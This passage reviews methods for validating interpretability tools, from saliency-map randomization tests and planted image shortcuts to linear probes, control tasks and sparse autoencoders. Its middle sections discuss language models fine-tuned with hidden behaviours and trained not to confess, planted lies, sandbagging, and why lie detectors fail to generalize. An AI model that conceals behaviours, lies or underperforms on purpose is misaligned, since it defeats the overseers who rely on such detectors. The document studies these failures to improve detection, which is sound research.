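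These arguments explain why a map would stay moderately similar after the weights are randomized, but not why it would barely change. Pixels that $\phi$ ignores should stay near zero, but random weights should still change the signs and relative sizes of the other scores.

### Signs, data and tasks

Some failures on these tests come from how researchers process the saliency maps. Sundararajan and Taly traced much of the apparent failure of integrated gradients to dropping the signs of the attribution scores and to black pixels, which always score zero. They argued that the earlier result didn't show that the method is untrustworthy, but they didn't claim to have shown that it can be trusted.

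Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by $x - x'$, the difference between the input and the baseline. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed maps with and without this factor on an Inception image classifier. As they randomized the network from the top down, the SSIM was about half as high without the factor as with it. They recommend comparing both versions because the factor depends on the image but not on the network's weights.

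They then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Both versions changed, with a median cosine similarity near zero. BERT represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, which removes most of the input's contribution to the pattern.

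Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that these maps are more sensitive to a model's weights when the input is text than when it is an image. That conclusion depends partly on the measure, because their main comparison used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The rank correlation for image maps also fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. We therefore can't assume that a result from images holds for a language model, but the difference between the two may be smaller than the main comparison suggests.

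Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), object to the images themselves. A handwritten digit is the only thing in an MNIST picture. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network also responds to it, because there is nothing else there. Two similar maps may then both be right. To remove this coincidence, they propose averaging the difference over several tasks:

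$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big) \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map for image $x$ from a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is a random network, and the last factor is the probability that the image came from task $t$. Yona and Greenfeld call the problem confounding, though strictly the task doesn't confound the comparison, because both maps explain the same image. The task determines how much difference there is to find between the maps.

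In one of their tasks, they deleted the bottom half of a digit with probability ½ and trained a network to detect the deletion. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and each network's map marked the object it had to recognize. They also placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation marked the espresso for a ResNet-18 fine-tuned to about 77% accuracy, but marked both objects for a random network.

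Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed each time, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other. However, they judged example maps by eye, and their trained and random networks differed in the lower layers as well as the upper ones. A network trained to find the espresso can learn early filters that suppress the baboon, and the map would show this because guided backpropagation depends on the lower layers. These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never reflects what a network has learned, but they don't show that it responds to the layers that turn features into a decision.

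### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two new versions of the weight test. The smooth version removes noise before comparing the maps. It adds random noise to the input $N$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and compares the averages:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e_i,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \hat e_i\right)$$

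The maps $e_i$ come from the trained network, the maps $\hat e_i$ come from the randomized one, and $\rho$ is a similarity measure, here SSIM. The paper recommends $N = 50$ because the results changed little beyond that.

Averaging over 50 samples raised the similarity for gradient-based methods and hardly affected guided backpropagation or the z+ rule, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise removed by averaging therefore accounts for only about a tenth of that gap.

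The smooth version of the test also has a practical drawback for training signals. It averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, so it evaluates a smoothed gradient even if the developer plans to put the plain gradient, with its noise, into the loss.

The efficient version drops the similarity measure and compares the complexity of the map before and after full randomization:

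$$q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

To compute $\xi$, the revised test sorts the attribution scores into $B = 100$ bins, and $p_i$ is the share of scores in bin $i$. If three quarters of the scores are in one bin and a quarter in another, $\xi$ is 0.56. If randomization spreads them evenly over four bins, $\xi$ rises to 1.39 and the test result is about 1.5. A tool that always returns the same kind of noise gets about 0, so the revised test is a clear improvement on the original.

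But the efficient version ignores where the scores are. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that scrambling a map's pixels leaves this kind of entropy unchanged. If randomization moved all the high scores from a bird to a branch, the efficient version would detect no change. It also assumes that a random network will have a more complex map, which may not be true of every model.

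The rankings also changed under the efficient version, where guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. No method was best across all the networks and data sets. Random attributions ranked lower than under the original test, but Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one LRP rule sometimes did slightly worse.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test's results should stay stable after a minor disturbance and change after a severe one, and a perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of network, data set and attribution methods, the original test averaged 0.61, the smooth version 0.62 and the efficient version 0.65.

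The order in which layers are randomized matters more when the tool will be used as a training signal. Binder and colleagues suggest starting from the bottom, which destroys strong activations that would otherwise persist. Hedström and colleagues found that randomizing a single layer reduced accuracy to chance in either order, but that maps, including those from guided backpropagation and the z+ rule, changed faster from the bottom up. Starting from the bottom therefore makes the test easier to pass for the wrong reason, because if the first layer is already random, a changed map doesn't show that the last layer had any effect on it.

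*FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on classifying crop diseases, tested SmoothGrad by randomizing progressively more of the network. The maps' rank correlation with the originals was 0.75 after randomizing only the classifier layer, 0.81 after also randomizing the last feature block, and 0.26 after randomizing the whole network. The whole-network result alone would look like a pass, but the first two show that the maps depend little on the layers nearest the decision.

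In *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025) score how well an explanation aligns with the model it explains, rather than counting change in the explanation as good in itself. Their benchmarks cover attribution maps, sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into simpler features), and language models that write explanations.

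### What a failure or a pass justifies

In the 2023 published version of their paper, Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects a map, not to rank methods. Used that way on a whole network, the test rejects almost no methods, since the maps from every method Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree. A developer choosing a training signal needs to know which weights change the map, and by how much.

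The criticisms affect failures and passes differently, and most of them suggest a control:

| Criticism | Result it weakens | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped signs, shared zeros or the input factor make maps look alike | Failure | Keep the signs, leave out the zeros, and compare maps with and without the factor |
| Strong activations and skip connections survive randomization | Failure with moderate similarity | Swap the class in the intact network |
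| The image contains only one object | Failure | Use images with two objects, one of which determines the label |
| Noise lowers similarity | Pass | Compare maps from the same network for almost identical inputs |
| Randomizing the lower layers changes the map | Pass | Randomize only the decision layers |

A tool can fail a randomization test for an understandable reason and still be unsuitable for training. Its map may stay the same because it reflects only $B(x)$, the part of the signal that bypasses the randomized weights $\theta$. Such a map may describe that part faithfully and be useful to someone studying the model. But $B$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so a penalty on the map gives those weights no gradient. Moderate similarity after randomization is acceptable if the rest of the map changes. Near-total invariance to randomizing the decision layers is a reason to reject the tool, especially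 if changing the target class in the original network also leaves the map unchanged, as it does for guided backpropagation.

Passing a randomization test shows only that a tool's output changes when the network's weights do. A tool that returns new random numbers each time it runs will pass, but its average penalty is the same for every setting of the weights, so it can't guide training. A tool that marked exactly the pixels the network ignores would also respond to changes in every layer, but penalizing marks on the background would then reward a classifier for using the background. To catch that error, researchers need a case where they already know which pixels determine the answer.

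## Checking a tool against a planted cause

Researchers can create a case with a known answer by planting the cause of a model's decision. They alter the training data so that a shortcut, such as a hospital's name printed on an X-ray, predicts the label, then train a model on that data. They confirm that the model uses the shortcut, for example by adding the name to other X-rays and checking whether the diagnosis changes. They then run the tool on this model and on a clean model that doesn't use the shortcut. The tool scores a hit if it marks the shortcut in the first model and a false alarm if it does so in the clean one.

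The intervention matters because a model may ignore a planted shortcut, in which case a tool is right not to mark it. Without the clean model, a tool that marks every conspicuous object would get a perfect result.

### Shortcuts in images

The basic designs come from three studies of small or medium-sized networks, published between 2020 and 2022. The earliest, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), pasted every bird in a data set onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network correctly classified 97% of backgrounds that had no animal in them, so the background alone was enough for it to choose a class.

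They used SSIM to compare the maps with a mask that puts all the importance on the background. Of 15 methods, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. A second mask, weighted by the map for the background without the animal, gave scores between 0.78 and 0.98. This mask is an easier target because it mainly tests whether the background part of the map stays the same when an animal is present. Guided backpropagation scored about as well as the plain gradient on both masks, so the test didn't reveal that it is insensitive to the last layers.

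The same study planted a different fault by flipping 10% of the training labels. The maps for a mislabelled image looked much like those from a network trained with the correct label (SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99). A tool that finds one kind of planted cause can therefore miss another.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a flaw in the bird-and-dog design. A network trained on those pictures can classify the animals alone, the backgrounds alone, and both together with high accuracy. The network may therefore use the animal as well as the background, so a map that marks the animal isn't necessarily wrong.

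Their own design makes the original content of the picture useless. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a manipulation, such as a watermark, to the images whose new label is positive. A classifier that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$ this is 50%, so a network that reaches 95% must be using the watermark. A correct map should then put nearly all its importance inside the region $R$ that the manipulation affects:

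$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The region also counts in images without a watermark, since a network can treat the absence of a watermark as evidence for the other class.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate similar bird species, each using one of five image manipulations: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. On the 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, no attribution method consistently put nearly all of the importance in the manipulated regions. SHAP, which estimates what each part of the picture contributes in combination with the others, did best. On average, it put 69% of the importance in regions that covered 40% of the picture, where a map with equal scores everywhere would have put 40%.

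The results for text were worse. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network classified over 97% of the reviews correctly. Some researchers read attention weights as importance scores, but the articles received only 8.6% of the network's total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

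*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added a systematic count of false alarms. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They measured how much a network $f$ relied on a signal tied to class $c$ by adding the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes:

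$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with signal}) = c \,\big|\, f(x) \neq c\big)$$

If adding the tag to 100 such X-rays moves 90 of them into class $c$, the score is 0.9. A network counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The table shows the SSIM between the maps for tagged images and a mask that marks only the tag. The number before the slash is for the network that relies on the tag, and the one after it is for the clean network.

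| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps often marked the tag almost as clearly in the clean network. Matching blank areas also raise SSIM, so the gap between the two networks' scores is more informative than either score alone. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores for both networks, and its gap was among the largest. That gap may come from the early layers, as in Yona and Greenfeld's experiments, so a more precise test would keep those layers fixed and retrain only the last ones.

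All four methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. They also gave no reliable warning when the test images lacked the planted signal, which is the situation facing someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. In a study with 200 people, participants who hadn't been warned about shortcuts did not clearly reject a faulty model, whichever explanation they saw. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

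### Behaviours in language models

More recent work plants behaviours in language models by fine-tuning them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. In test scenarios, every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

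An AI agent then questioned each model and tried to name the behaviour, with or without an extra tool. On models with the milder training against confession, tools that read or alter activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model was document-trained, but left it at about 34% if the model was conversation-trained. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than without them, regardless of how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

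These rates measure the agent as well as the tool. In a model that cheats on programming tests, one tool found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. A developer who wants to use the tool's output in a training loss would need to score that output directly.

### Lies and the beliefs behind them

Lies are harder to plant than other behaviours. On a common definition, a model lies when it states something false while believing the opposite, so the experimenter has to confirm the belief as well as the statement. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers doesn't show that it is lying. The model may be following a learned reflex, playing a role, or stating a false belief it has adopted, so a detector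 that doesn't flag those answers may be correct.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of planted models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They therefore built 13 new ones from two Qwen models. Some treat the user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers discarded responses whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also checked whether the belief affected unrelated tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on the newer Qwen used the planted gender in 78% of these cases, and those built on the older one in 60%.

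To measure false alarms, they asked control questions in the same form, such as whether the model knows the user's age, which it can honestly deny. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, which is 0.5 for guessing. Moving from lies that a prompt had requested to lies instilled by training had a large effect:

- **A linear probe on the answer** fell from 0.85 to 0.52.
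- **A probe on the model's yes-or-no reply to "did you lie?"** fell from 0.81 to 0.65.
- **A classifier based on replies to unrelated questions** fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

A separate language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies. This figure is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief.

They also ran the gender test with a prompt in place of fine-tuning. The probe on the answer and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance, so both fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

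Other results vary with the kind of lie. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, covers models prompted to lie and models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that probes and question-based classifiers performed near chance in many of its settings.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies from 12 settings without training the models to lie. They asked a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognize the lies. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer. It rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

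Detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). But training on false claims of being unable to handle text drawings helped detectors catch deliberately bad chess moves, perhaps because both involve a claimed inability. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. About a quarter of their labels changed when a stronger model reviewed them, so the labels are uncertain.

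### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The most serious objection to planted models is that planting may leave an unnaturally clear trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces in text unrelated to what the models had been fine-tuned on. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

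$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_n)\Big)$$

$h_j$ is the activation vector at token position $j$ in the middle layer. To translate the difference into words, the researchers inserted it into a short prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted. They also added a scaled-up copy to the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the predicted tokens were culinary words, and the answers turned into recipes.

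The study covered 33 planted models, 20 of them trained on false facts. An AI agent that received the activation results and could question the models five times identified the general topic or aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. Without any questions, it still did so for 82%. The best agent that could only chat with the models reached 39%, even with 50 questions. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

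Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards baking on every input. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lies along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions of ordinary text improved in two, as overfitting would imply, but the result for the third was unclear.

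A constant shift can make a probe look better than it is. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $d$ to every activation, the probe's score becomes

$$w \cdot (h + d) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot d$$

Planting a lie in a model can raise or lower the tool's score by the same amount on every input, whether or not the model is lying. A test that compares the planted model with the original could count this shift as successful detection. Comparing the planted model's lies with its own honest answers, as Cooney and colleagues do with their control questions, cancels the shift, but not any traces of the planting that appear only on the planted topic.

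As a remedy, Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible while making sure the model still learns the planted behaviour. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. But mixing can also weaken the behaviour. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

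Researchers can also test tools on behaviour that nobody planted for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly. On 90 questions about such subjects, asking the censored model to classify its own answers worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated data had similar accuracy.

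Those probes did better than the ones Cooney and colleagues tried on planted models, so a planted test can also make a tool look worse than it would be in practice. But the two sets of probes had different tasks. Spotting a false statement about history may require only knowledge of the facts, whereas there is no public record of what a model believes about its user.

### What a training signal must also do

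A developer can also use a planted behaviour to test whether the tool's score has two properties that a training signal needs. The score should fall when the behaviour is removed, and it should stay the same when only the wording or format of the answers changes. To check the first, the developer retrains the planted model until an intervention confirms that the behaviour is gone, then runs the tool again on the same inputs. To check the second, the developer changes the wording or format but keeps the behaviour, then compares the scores.

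Suppose a lie detector gives an average score of 0.8 to a model that has been made to lie, 0.7 after retraining has removed the lies, and 0.3 when the model tells the same lies in a different style. The detector catches the original lies, but training the model to lower this score would reward a change of style much more than honesty. This is a realistic danger for language models because they write the text that the detector scores, and the detectors of Hopkins and colleagues relied heavily on surface features.

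The clean networks in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues give a rough idea of how attribution maps would do in the first comparison. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better in the clean network than in the network that relied on the tag, so a loss that penalised this match would favour the network that uses the shortcut.

Zhou and colleagues also tracked the share of importance each method assigned to the manipulated region while their networks were learning to use it. The share should have risen with accuracy, but it did so consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. The trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations of method and manipulation. A score that hardly rises while a network learns a shortcut is unlikely to fall reliably when the network stops using it.

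## Tests for probes and learned features

A planted behaviour gives a developer one case with a known cause. Other tests need no planting, so a developer can run them on the same model that the tool will help to train. These tests randomize weights or labels, as some tests of attribution maps do. Researchers compute an attribution map directly from a network, but they have to fit a probe to it. An existing probe would almost certainly fail on a network with new random weights, and its failure would reveal nothing. For a fair comparison, researchers fit a new probe to the random network, and such probes often do surprisingly well.

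### Why a probe can succeed on an untrained network

A layer with random weights scrambles its input but usually keeps most of the information. Suppose the input is $(x_1, x_2)$ and a random layer computes

$$h_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2$$

If the label depends on $x_1$, a probe with weights $(1, -1)$ recovers $x_1$ exactly, because $h_1 - h_2 = x_1$. The layer has learned nothing, since the probe found these weights from its own labelled examples.

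The same holds for any random matrix $R$, since

$$w \cdot (Rx) = (R^T w) \cdot x$$

A linear probe on the random layer is therefore a linear probe on the input, and if $R$ is invertible, it can represent every linear rule on the input. ReLUs lose some information, but a wide random layer with ReLUs also lets a linear probe draw curved boundaries that no linear rule on the raw input could. On the MNIST digits, Alain and Bengio got 8% test error from the raw images and 2% from the random features of untrained layers.

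In language, too, random layers still carry information about which words are in a sentence, and a probe can learn from its labels that "terrible" usually means a bad review. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) cites a 2017 result in which linear probes on random BiLSTMs, an older kind of language network, reached 80.7% accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The paper extended the test to random versions of models such as GPT-2, using other data. Accuracy in its runs averaged only 57.8% but reached 76% at best. Because results vary this much, a single random network makes a poor baseline.

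### Comparing the model with random copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

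To run the test, a researcher fits a probe to the trained model and records its accuracy, then re-randomizes the model's weights $B$ times and fits a new probe of the same kind to each copy. If $k$ of the copies score at least as high as the trained model, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

The extra 1 counts the trained model itself, as if it were one more random copy. With $B = 100$, the p-value is about 0.01 if no copy matches the trained model and 0.059 if five do, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If no copy matches, twenty copies are enough to get below that threshold, since 1/21 is about 0.048. The test doesn't require retraining the model.

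The paper first applied the test to BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences. At each layer, it averaged the activations over the tokens and fitted a linear probe for positive or negative sentiment. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the 100 random copies. At the usual threshold, at least five copies matched or beat the trained model at each layer, though the trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers.

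This result shows that the accuracy of these probes is poor evidence that BERT has learned anything about sentiment. It doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment, because averaging over tokens discards much of the word order, which a trained network should handle better than a random one. The average mostly records which words occur.

Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did significantly better on the trained BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the token embeddings, the input vectors for each token, and remains after passing through random layers.

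A third experiment kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m, a small language model, and randomized only the layers above them. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Using the embeddings alone, they explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the copies with random layers.

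Randomizing all the weights tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the rest tests whether the later layers added anything. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. This doesn't help with an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same score. It makes more sense for tools that read individual neurons.

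If a lie detector works no better on the trained model than on copies with random weights, that is a serious failure. Those copies have no beliefs and can't lie, so a probe that separates lies from honest answers equally well on them must be relying on the wording of the text. The same result matters less for a toxicity probe, because toxic wording is much of what the developer wants to detect, but it means the probe offers little that a simple text classifier wouldn't.

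### Control labels and selectivity

A probe can also score well by memorizing. A linear probe with $n$ weights and a bias can fit any labels on $n + 1$ examples, apart from special arrangements such as three points in a line when $n = 2$. Each activation vector in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, has 2,304 numbers, so a probe can fit random labels on all of about 2,300 examples. Testing on new examples helps only if they don't share words or questions with the training examples, because a probe can memorize the answer for each word or question.

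Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize in this way. They gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be tag 17, for example, whatever the sentence. Nothing about language connects "cat" with 17, so a probe can get the label right only by learning it from the control data. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

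$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a linear probe identifies the part of speech of 97% of words and gets 71% of the control labels right. Its selectivity is 26 percentage points. A larger probe with hidden layers gets 97.5% on the real task and 93% on the control task, so its selectivity is 4.5 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but it could have reached that accuracy largely by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as multilayer probes and were more selective. On a harder grammatical task, multilayer probes were more accurate, and redesigning them made them more selective but slightly less accurate. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, often didn't improve their selectivity.

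*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because the best solution to one is simply to memorize each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unfamiliar words. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The control task may therefore be easier than the real one for reasons that have little to do with the probe.

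*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity gave a misleading ranking. Its method reads a model through a trained prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 94.28% on parts of speech and 74.48% on the control labels, and the difference of 19.8 points made it the least selective in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the misleading result to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on the control task. A model's activations usually reveal which word they belong to, which is the only information a control task requires.

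In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that relies on many examples or a complicated rule requires more bits, even if it ends up just as accurate. They argue that this measure avoids the tuning needed to make an ordinary probe selective.

Researchers still use control labels, adapted to whatever a probe might memorize. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies which activations from a model's written reasoning help it recover an answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main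 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Developers could run a similar control on a lie detector. If each question appears in many conversations, they can give every question a random "lie" or "honest" label, fit the probe on some of the conversations and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the probe can learn a label for each question, so its score on real lies may come partly from memorizing which questions had dishonest answers.

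*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model's activations encode the property. That is true in a weak sense, but the encoding may not be due to training. A probe for sentiment could also have high selectivity on a network with random weights, because the network passes the words along and words predict sentiment. A developer therefore needs to measure selectivity to test the probe, and to compare the model with random copies to test what training contributed.

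### Data from another distribution

Probes often rely on some regularity that is specific to their training data. To find out, a researcher tests the probe on data where the property is the same but the topic, format or source is different, and measures the drop:

$$\text{drop} = \text{accuracy on familiar data} - \text{accuracy on new data}$$

Random copies of the model are a useful comparison here too. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 88% on the trained model and from 85% to 65% on random copies. The gap between them has grown from 10 points to 23, which suggests that the trained model represents something more general than the shortcuts available in the text.

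*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) compared probes on trained and random language models, using 17 data sets for grammar and meaning. It removed the test items that a probe could answer by remembering identical items from its training data. Accuracy then fell for both kinds of model, so probes on both had relied on memory to some extent. It fell further for the random models in 11 of the data sets, and in 8 of those the drop was more than twice as large. In these 11, the removed items had therefore made the gap between trained and random models look smaller than it was.

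This is a mild change, since the remaining items still come from the same source. Lie detectors face much larger ones. For example, the answer probe of Cooney and colleagues failed when it moved from lies the model was prompted to tell to lies it was trained to tell. A developer who uses a probe as a training signal should expect a change of this kind, because training alters what the model writes. Testing on new data can't reproduce every such change, but a probe that fails on a different kind of lie before training is unlikely to work on the kinds that training might produce.

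### Changing what the probe reads

The three tests so far can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To find out, researchers remove the information and check whether the model's behaviour changes. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the simplest way is to remove the part of the activations that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

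The invented lie detector from earlier has $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$, and the model it is used on lies when $h_1 + 2h_2$ is large. For $h = (3, 1)$, removing the probe's direction gives $(3, 1) - (2, -1) = (1, 2)$, and the probe's score falls from 4 to −1. But $h_1 + 2h_2$ is still 5, so the model still lies, which shows that it doesn't use the probe's direction.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They erased properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how much the predictions changed. They found that a probe can easily read a property that the model doesn't use to predict words.

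In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a probe's direction influence the model's behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction in layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones, whether or not the sentence contains a negation. It was highly accurate (AUROC 0.98).

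To split the direction into parts, they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In its basic form it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b_D$$

Here $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, and $d_i$ is the direction that feature adds to the rebuilt activations $\hat h$. Training uses no human labels. It minimizes $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, which penalizes both reconstruction error and feature activity. The SAE in this study had 16,384 features.

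Apart from constants, the probe's score is approximately $\sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by a gradient-based estimate of how strongly a small change in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 2 features appeared in both top-16 lists, compared with 0.02 expected by chance.

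They then removed groups of 16 features by subtracting each feature's contribution $f_i d_i$ from the activations. One group contained features that ranked high on both lists. They chose another by optimizing for the features that contributed most to the probe's score, taking into account how active each feature was. The table shows how many answers changed and how far the probe's score moved, averaged over five runs.

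| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

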